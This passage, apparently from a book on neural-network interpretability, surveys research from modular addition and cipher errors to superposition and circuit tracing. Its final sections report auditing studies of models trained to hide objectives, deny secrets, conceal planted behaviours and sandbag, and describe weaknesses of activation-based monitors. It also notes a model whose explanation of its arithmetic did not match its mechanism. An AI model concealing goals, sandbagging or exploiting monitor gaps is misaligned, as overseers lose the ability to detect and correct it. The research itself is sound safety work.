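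An investigator can measure this dependence from outside. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so trying them all is easy. Zhong and colleagues grouped the inputs by the difference between the two numbers and measured how much the right answer's logit varied within each group. They then divided the average variation within groups by the variation across all inputs. A result near 0 means the difference accounts for nearly all the variation, as it should in a pizza network. They obtained 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary, trainable attention, and concluded that the first used the pizza method and the second the clock method.

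Their other tests required white-box access. In one, they compared how the logits respond to small changes in the internal vectors of the two numbers. The pizza method uses only the average of the vectors, so the same change to either one should have the same effect. The similarity was 99 percent in the first network and 33 percent in the second. In another test, they isolated single circles inside the first network and compared its logits with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation, but the clock formula still explained 75 percent. Without the pizza formula, a researcher might have taken the 75 percent as reasonable support for the clock method.

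Two studies from 2025 dispute that the networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* concludes that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In its exact form, the theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours answers at regular intervals, such as roughly every fourth number, and only the right answer is favoured by every group.

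In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the sums that enter the first layer of neurons after attention, both in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and in hundreds of new ones. In both published networks, these sums formed the same flat disc, the shape expected from the pizza method. The researchers concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in such networks. They also found that neither the logit test nor the test with small internal changes always separates networks with fixed attention from those with trainable attention.

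The two designs still differed. Both measures had clearly different distributions for the two designs, and some neurons in the networks with trainable attention also responded to a product of the inputs, which the disc alone does not explain. Zhong and colleagues had found a real difference in the outputs, but it was weaker evidence about the internal steps than they thought. The logit test identifies a class of methods in which the distance between the numbers matters. Whether two methods in this class count as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

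### Errors on a simple cipher

Mistakes can also be evidence of which method a model uses. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. In Rejewski's notation, a shift of 3 is the permutation P³. Anyone who knows the shift can decode any text exactly, whether or not it makes sense.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would nevertheless do better when the decoded text was likely, because they are trained largely by predicting likely text. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51 percent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. Sometimes it replaced the message with a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

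Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, designed a test to separate this effect from others. They gave GPT-4 seven-letter strings to decode at all 25 possible shifts. The answers ranged from ordinary words, such as "mariner", to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 got none right at most shifts when prompted for the answer directly, but its average accuracy was 32 percent when the prompt included an example decoded letter by letter. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

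Each of the methods that Prabhakar and colleagues considered predicts a different pattern of accuracy:

| Possible method | Expected accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy with the letter-by-letter example |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule exactly | 100 percent at every shift | 32 percent on average |
| Count through the alphabet with occasional slips | Lower when there are more steps to count | Fell from shift 1 to shift 12, then recovered at the highest shifts |
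| Recall ciphers that are common in the training text | Highest at shift 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers | Highest at shift 13 |
| Favour likely text | Higher for ordinary words | At shift 13, 70 percent for ordinary words and 26 percent for nonsense |

The recovery in accuracy at high shifts suggests that GPT-4 counts in both directions. A text with a shift of 25 can be decoded by going back 25 places or forward one. If each step had a 2 percent chance of going wrong, a seven-letter word would be decoded correctly 87 percent of the time with one step per letter, but only 18 percent with twelve. The errors support this explanation. At a shift of 22, for instance, many of the wrong letters would have been right for a shift of 4, as if GPT-4 had counted four places back instead of forward.

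No single method in the table predicts the whole pattern. Prabhakar and colleagues separated the effects with a statistical model and found that the number of steps, how common the shift was and how likely the answer was each had a significant influence. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

They also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote down as it worked with the answer it finally gave. Each column covers 100 strings.

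| Written steps and final answer | Shift 4, ordinary words | Shift 4, nonsense | Shift 13, ordinary words | Shift 13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Steps wrong, answer right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

For ordinary words at shift 13, GPT-4 gave the right answer after writing wrong steps 55 times in 100, which would hardly ever happen if the answer depended only on the written steps. Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 could turn a nearly correct string into a real word. This can't explain the 19 nonsense strings, for which Prabhakar and colleagues suggest a direct, memorised route from the cipher text to the answer. The written letters still mattered. When the prompt told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about what it had been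 without any steps.

These experiments narrow the explanation of GPT-4's behaviour to a mixture of counting, recall and a preference for likely text. They do not show how the network counts, or whether it has separate parts for counting and recall.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on shift ciphers was much better, but still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. It did equally well at shifts 12 and 13 when the answer was very likely, but better at shift 13, the more common one, when the answer was less likely.

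These percentages do not describe the models of 2026, which are far stronger than o1-preview. A model that decodes every message correctly leaves no errors to analyse, but it may leave other evidence. When McCoy and colleagues asked o1-preview to form acronyms, it was right 100 percent of the time with the first letters of the words and 99.9 percent of the time with the second letters, which is a much rarer task. It used far more tokens for the rarer task. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported its length, so an outside investigator could see that one task took more work.

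### Tracing 36 + 59 inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) could compare a model's answer, its own explanation and its internal activity. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

Single neurons in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they diagrammed how the features influenced one another and the output. They tested the diagram by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

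For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two parallel routes. The approximate route adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. Its features detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table then indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together the routes give 95. For example, if the approximate route narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 would end in 5.

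When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it does not match the diagram. When the researchers traced the answer in the longer conversation, they found the same addition features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Its training text contains many human explanations of carrying, so it can produce one whatever method it uses to add.

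An investigator could not easily have found the mismatch from the answers. Both methods give 95, and even a mistake could fit either one. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but so does someone who finds the right last digit and underestimates the sum by ten. The investigator would have needed many errors, or a complete set of logits, to have a chance of telling the methods apart.

Interventions provided stronger evidence. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model gave the year as 1998. The feature therefore affects the last digit of the answer even when the prompt does not look like arithmetic.

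Lindsey and colleagues thus identified part of a mechanism, but they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are among these successes. The substitute only approximates the model. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain how each head computes its pattern.

### Internal checks from 2026

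Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model could produce a rhyme by choosing the last word in advance and writing towards it, or by writing freely and looking for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line. In about half of the poems they examined, features for possible rhyming words were already active at the line break before the second line. When they activated features for a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

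*Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined a similar question in the open Qwen3 models, using pairs of prompts that differed in one word. In one pair, a woman wanders home alone "into the dark" or "into the night". The outputs show that the choice of word affects the rhyme. To find out where the model stores this information, the researchers ran the "dark" prompt but replaced the activations for "dark" with those for "night" from the other prompt. The model then ended its next line with "light".

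This worked when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, but replacing those at the line break had no clear effect in models of any size. The effect at the last word first became reliable in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it peaked at 0.48, and it rose to 0.74 in the 32-billion-parameter model. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts. They show where the information about the rhyme comes from, but the model could still look back at the first line's last word when it reaches the end of the second line. This makes the result weaker evidence for planning than the Claude experiment, in which the researchers controlled the final word itself. The result also shows that models producing similar rhymes may not store the information in the same place.

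*Represented but misread* (2026) compares two versions of the same model, one before and one after fine-tuning on example answers. On a set of textbook summaries, the two versions of the open model OLMo 2 gave different scores. Fine-tuning might have changed how the model represents the text, or how it uses that representation to answer. Both would change the score, so the answers alone could not separate these explanations. The researchers exchanged activations between the two versions:

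| Activations taken from the other version | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| Those at the text, in any layer tested | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 to −0.44 |
| Those after the text, in layer 14 | −0.59 | −0.02 |

Exchanging the activations at the text hardly changed the scores, while exchanging those after the text roughly swapped them. Fine-tuning had therefore mainly changed how OLMo 2 used the text. In the early layers, the activations at the instruction before the text also contributed to the difference. The same was true of Apertus, another open model, but its activations at the text also contributed.

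## Why recovered weights do not explain a trained network

A neural network can learn to imitate Enigma without being given the wiring. Greydanus (2018), in *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used examples to train a recurrent network to decipher messages. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. This one had 3,000 memory units and more than 30 million weights. For each example, a program chose a three-letter key and enciphered random letters on a simulated Enigma set to that key. The network received the key and 14 letters of cipher text and had to produce the plain text. Its accuracy passed 99 percent after about 10 million examples and several days on a graphics processor.

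The simulated machine was much simpler than the one the Poles faced, with no plugboard cables and a fixed rotor order and ring settings. Only the starting position varied. When Greydanus tried to vary the rotors and rings as well, the network learned too slowly. The network also made more mistakes on messages longer than its training examples. It needed at least a million examples with both plaintext and ciphertext, and Greydanus points out that Rejewski used far less data.

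A system can imitate this machine perfectly without containing anything like a rotor. Without cables, the machine performs one fixed set of 13 swaps at each of its 17,576 rotor positions. A table of all 17,576 × 13 = 228,488 swaps, and a rule for which position comes next, would be enough to decipher every message correctly. The network has more than a hundred weights for each entry in that table.

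To test whether the network had memorised each key separately, Greydanus left one key, KEY, out of training. The network still deciphered 20 test messages that used it. This makes it unlikely that the network stored a separate table for each key, but it could still have stored a single table of rotor positions. A message that starts one place earlier, at KEX, passes through the same positions one letter later, so all of them had appeared in training.

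Knowing the wiring is more useful than having a table when the machine changes. Someone with the wiring can swap two rotors on paper and work out what the new arrangement will do. The network was trained on only one of the six rotor orders, and nothing in that training would make it accurate on the other five.

A network's weights stay fixed in use, as a rotor's wires do, but a list of them does not explain the network the way a list of wiring explained Enigma. Greydanus's Enigma had 91 wires, 26 in each of three rotors and 13 in the reflector, and each had one job, joining two contacts. The division into rotors and reflector also showed where one operation ended and the next began. A network's designers divide it into layers, attention heads and neurons, but they do not give each of these a job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats the researcher Chris Olah's remark that such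 systems are "grown more than they are built". Training may spread one job over many parts or give one part several jobs.

### A network that people designed

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that shows how much a human design helps people understand a network from its weights. Solvers received every weight of a network and had to find out what it did. They could have learned very little from queries alone, because the network returned 0 for almost every input.

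Jane Street's account follows a student called Alex. He saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so a person must have chosen them. The last two layers were easy to read. They compared 16 numbers from the earlier layers with 16 stored ones. For a number v and a stored number x, they calculated

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

If x is 7, v = 7 gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, while v = 9 gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 and v = 5 gives 0. The final unit added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so its output was positive only if all 16 numbers matched.

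The rest of the network was much harder. Alex merged units that only passed a value along, which reduced about two million units to 75,000. He then tried programs that search for an input meeting a list of conditions, but they failed. After many days, he asked what a person would build to make such a search fail. The layer widths repeated a pattern 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a calculation that turns a text into a short code and is hard to reverse. He compared several common hash functions with the values inside the network, and MD5 matched.

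Alex now knew that the 16 stored numbers were the MD5 hash of the answer, and eventually he found the two English words that produced it. Knowing the program also let him match neurons to the variables in MD5. He found that the network failed on inputs longer than 32 characters, an error its designers had not known about.

Alex had all the weights from the start, but he made progress only when he recognised a program that people had already written. Rejewski similarly guessed that the German designers had connected the entry drum in alphabetical order. A trained network has no designer whose habits an investigator could guess, although training sometimes arrives at a method people already know.

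*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found that recognition also helps an AI system read weights. Kundu trained small networks to play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, then gave their weights to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and asked which game each one played. Claude named Pong and Freeway in five attempts out of five and Breakout in four, but never Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with the largest weights and matched them with memory maps (lists of what each byte stores) that it had learned in training. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man but remembered no map that fitted them.

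Simulating a network accurately does not amount to describing it either. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to calculate the output of networks with about 2,000 weights. With ordinary code handling some of the steps, the model was right 99 percent of the time on networks it had not seen. They then trained language models to answer questions about such networks and used the answers to judge which networks had been tampered with. When one tampered and one untampered network were picked at random, the tampered one got the higher suspicion score 73 percent of the time if the model had started from the simulator's training, and 81 percent if it had not.

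### Neurons that respond to several things

If every neuron stood for one concept, an investigator could label the neurons and then study how they interact. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, however, if it uses combinations. In this example, four neurons represent six concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
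| car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tea | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| rain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| chess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A unit in the next layer can detect "cat" by adding the first two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. The result is 1 for "cat" and 0 for each of the other concepts. If "car" and "rain" occur together, neurons 1 and 2 are both on and the unit wrongly detects a cat. The code works well when such combinations are rare. But someone who studies neuron 1 alone will find that it responds to cats, cars and tea, and may see no pattern.

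Researchers call this kind of sharing superposition. It became the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of superposition, many researchers, including Lindsey and colleagues, analyse a trained substitute instead of the model's own neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition, arguing that he and others misread the early examples. They saw most of the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, an image model whose design faults made its later layers hard to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements, without changing its size or training data, and could then easily interpret at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer. In his view, most mixed neurons start by detecting one concept and then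 extend to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in a language model as two separate units. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these units have one main job and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained, though he says the exact figure depends on what counts as a single job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons. He presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

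Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with experiments. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, another model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, in a test against random text. Some neurons still did several unrelated jobs.

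*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the answer "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

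These results make superposition look like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2023, but they do not reduce a large model to a short list of parts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token.

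testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers wanted to understand networks partly to anticipate behaviour nobody had seen. A description that predicts a neuron's response to ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs that cause such behaviour.

### Parts that take over from others

Breaking one wire in Enigma's right-hand rotor would disable one pair of keys at each rotor position. No other wire would carry the current in its place, so a mechanic could identify the broken wire from the keys that failed.

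Language models are often less affected by the loss of a component. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they switched these heads off, other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the name, and the model still favoured the right answer.

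Such backups can mislead anyone who tests parts one at a time. Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and head B adds 3 only when A is off. Switching off either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, because B replaces A's contribution when A is off and adds nothing when A is on. An investigator might conclude that neither head matters, yet switching off both lowers the logit by 3. Testing every pair would reveal this case, but 1,000 parts have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

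Facts can be spread out in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. This redundancy made it harder to find all the relevant neurons, but most of those involved represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

### Thousands of explanations for 25 numbers

Several explanations can fit a network even when it has few parts and all its weights are known. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which has only 25 weights and constants in total. It learned XOR, a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or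 looking for the pair 1, 0 and the pair 0, 1 separately.

They first looked for circuits, smaller networks made by deleting some neurons and connections. The usual test of a circuit is whether it gives the same answers as the whole network. Of all the possible circuits, 85 passed perfectly.

They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, and again found several answers. For example, to interpret a neuron that computes ReLU(0.4x + 0.6y), we have to decide which of its values count as "off" (0) and which as "on" (1).

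| Inputs x and y | Neuron's value | Values above 0.2 count as on | Values above 0.5 count as on | Values above 0.8 count as on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the lowest threshold, the neuron computes "x or y". With the middle one it copies y, and with the highest it computes "x and y". We know the neuron's weights exactly, but we can't use them to choose between these descriptions. Later neurons rule out some combinations, since their interpretations must follow from the earlier ones. The 85 circuits still had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

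Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two ways of calculating XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested these neurons by swapping activations, as in the rhyme experiments on Qwen3. If a neuron represents a step, giving it the value it has on another input should change the output as that method predicts. Both methods passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons.

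When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. The number fell as they trained a network on more logical rules at once, up to about four, perhaps because the network then had fewer neurons available for each rule. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

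These are toy networks, and the researchers acknowledge that language models may behave differently. They considered only explanations in terms of logical operations. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

These explanations all describe the same fixed weights but differ on what the network does with them. Unlike the 26 versions of Rejewski's rotor, they do not come from a symmetry. Méloux and colleagues point out that the differences need not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the output, since several explanations may work equally well for that. They matter more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because the explanations may point to different neurons.

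### Testing the methods on a known machine

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine people already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the 6502, an early home computer chip with about 3,500 transistors. They knew every connection and could record every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

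In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the other two. These transistors carried out basic operations that only one of the games happened to need, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have called one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting patterns but did not show how the chip processes information. An engineer would explain the chip in terms of an adder, registers and other units, and the analysis did not reveal this division.

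A second warning from neuroscience is that an analysis can find patterns that do not exist. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots of brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods similarly give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

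As a control of this kind, Kundu included ten networks with random starting weights among those Claude had to identify, and Claude correctly called all ten untrained. It did worse with some trained networks. When Kundu asked which language each of three text models had learned, Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although only one of the models had been trained on English.

### Mechanisms that researchers have found

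Some mechanisms recur in networks trained by different people on different data, which makes it less likely that researchers have imagined them. Kundu's three text models learned from Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. Each developed one strong induction head, the kind of attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Kundu removed the layers that linked the models to actual characters, so Claude could not run them on text. Instead, Claude multiplied tables of weights to see which heads could work together, and it found the strong induction head in all 15 attempts. In two of the models, it also named other heads that did little copying.

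The weights were enough to identify this mechanism. But Claude could look for a known pattern, because Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads in 2022. Alex did much the same once he suspected a hash function. A mechanism that nobody has described would be harder to recognise.

Interventions gave the strongest support for the traced account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. But two repairs to the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B show that a successful intervention does not always identify the cause of a behaviour.

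Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and so failed most mathematics problems. Kundu, Takehi and colleagues (2026) gave its weights to GPT-6 Astra, which traced the fault to a single direction in the vectors that two layers produced. Removing that direction changed only 0.016 percent of the weights and raised the share of correct answers on 500 problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Given the same task, Claude left the inner layers alone and changed the last step, where Qwen chooses its next token. It made that choice more random and changed the logit of the word "Wait", among other changes, and the score rose from 6.7 to 58.1 percent.

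Both repairs worked, although they changed different parts of the model. Astra's edit is better evidence about where the repetition came from, because it acted on something specific inside the model. Claude's edit scored higher, which shows that someone can fix a fault without finding its source. Kundu estimates that about a third of the improvement in mathematics came from more random choices.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the mechanisms during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so there were fewer paths to follow.

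One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that had opened it, either single or double. In the sparse model, one neuron detected any quotation mark and another distinguished the two kinds. An attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the text, where the model output the matching mark. The few parts in this circuit could still do the task after the researchers switched off the rest of the model. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

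Sparse models come much closer to Enigma, where each wire had an identifiable job. But they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and a clear mechanism found in a small sparse model may differ from the one a large ordinary model uses.

### Less ambitious aims

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress more directly.

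Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by taking them apart into components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team has found it more tractable to translate a model's internal activity into text. It now gives priority to work that could improve the safety of AI systems immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it continues some basic research.

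*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to make such translations. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn a vector of activations into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into a vector. Training rewards both for making the new vector resemble the original. Leaving something important out of the description makes the original vector harder to reconstruct, so training favors descriptions that include it.

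This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. The researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

Such a translation can show what information a model holds at one point, but not how the model arrived at it or what it will do with it. Similarly, a lamp on one contact of Enigma's middle rotor would show that current had reached that contact, but the mechanic would still need the wiring to explain how it got there. Knowing the content may be enough to warn someone that a model is pursuing a forbidden plan. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main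 defence.

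## Auditing models with and without access to their insides

Auditing a model is a narrower task than explaining the whole network, because an auditor only needs to find out whether the model has a particular kind of fault. To compare auditing methods, researchers train a fault into a model and ask people or programs to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers can then compare how often auditors succeed with outputs alone and with access to the model's insides.

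### Searching for something planted

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, even where those scores are mistaken, and to conceal this objective. Reward models are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

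This result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind, because the successful teams had the model's weights and could also search its training data. Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so later studies mostly used language models as auditors.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another answered questions as if the user were a woman, yet claimed not to know the user's gender. A third followed encoded instructions but would not decode them. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret.

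In all three settings, the methods that did best had the auditor write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Tools that read the model's activations also helped consistently, but less. Writing the start of the reply requires more access than a normal chat window gives.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison using 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. Half were trained on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on invented documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess to it. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version, then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

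| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it uses | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5 percent |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | Outputs | 58.0 percent |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | Outputs | 53.2 percent |
| Many replies with the first words supplied | Outputs | 51.6 percent |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | Activations | 22.3 percent |

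In the three best methods, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The results also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Text continuation succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, probably because it led them to produce documents like those in their training. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

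Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the four groups of models, those that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. In one of these models, which was biased against AI regulation, ordinary chat found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that are easier to interpret, raised this to 8, while two of the prompting methods found the bias in 15.

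These figures depend on the agent as well as the tools. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Some of the planted behaviours may also have been too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only 7 showed their behaviour clearly in response to suitable prompts.

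### When the model's explanation is wrong

A tool that looks inside a model can seem useful simply because nobody asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models. Each made yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes when logging is off and oversight is low. Some models had learned to explain their true rule, some had learned no explanation, and others had learned to cite facts that didn't affect the decision. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

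When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measured how much a small change to each part of the input would affect the decision, much as a saliency map does. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit, because they mainly showed which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones decided the answer.

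*Pando* also gives a mathematical limit on what such tools can add. Let I be the information, in natural-log units (nats), that a tool provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has from the prompts, replies and explanations. The tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(I/2). If I is 0.02, for example, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer can make prompting more effective. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors without internal access did better on models whose reasoning mentioned the planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

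Text descriptions of activations, which Anthropic already uses in some monitors, have a different weakness. A description can fit its activation well and still contain a false claim. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language model used such descriptions to pick the right activation out of 40 in 95 percent of cases. But replacing one claim in a description with a false one increased the angular error of the match by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims, but found that training the tool that writes the descriptions for longer could make it worse at some audits.

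### Deciding whether there is anything to find

Every model in the experiments above had something to find, but a real auditor must also avoid accusing a harmless model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave five models to a team of three or four people. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless but behaved oddly, for example by switching languages.

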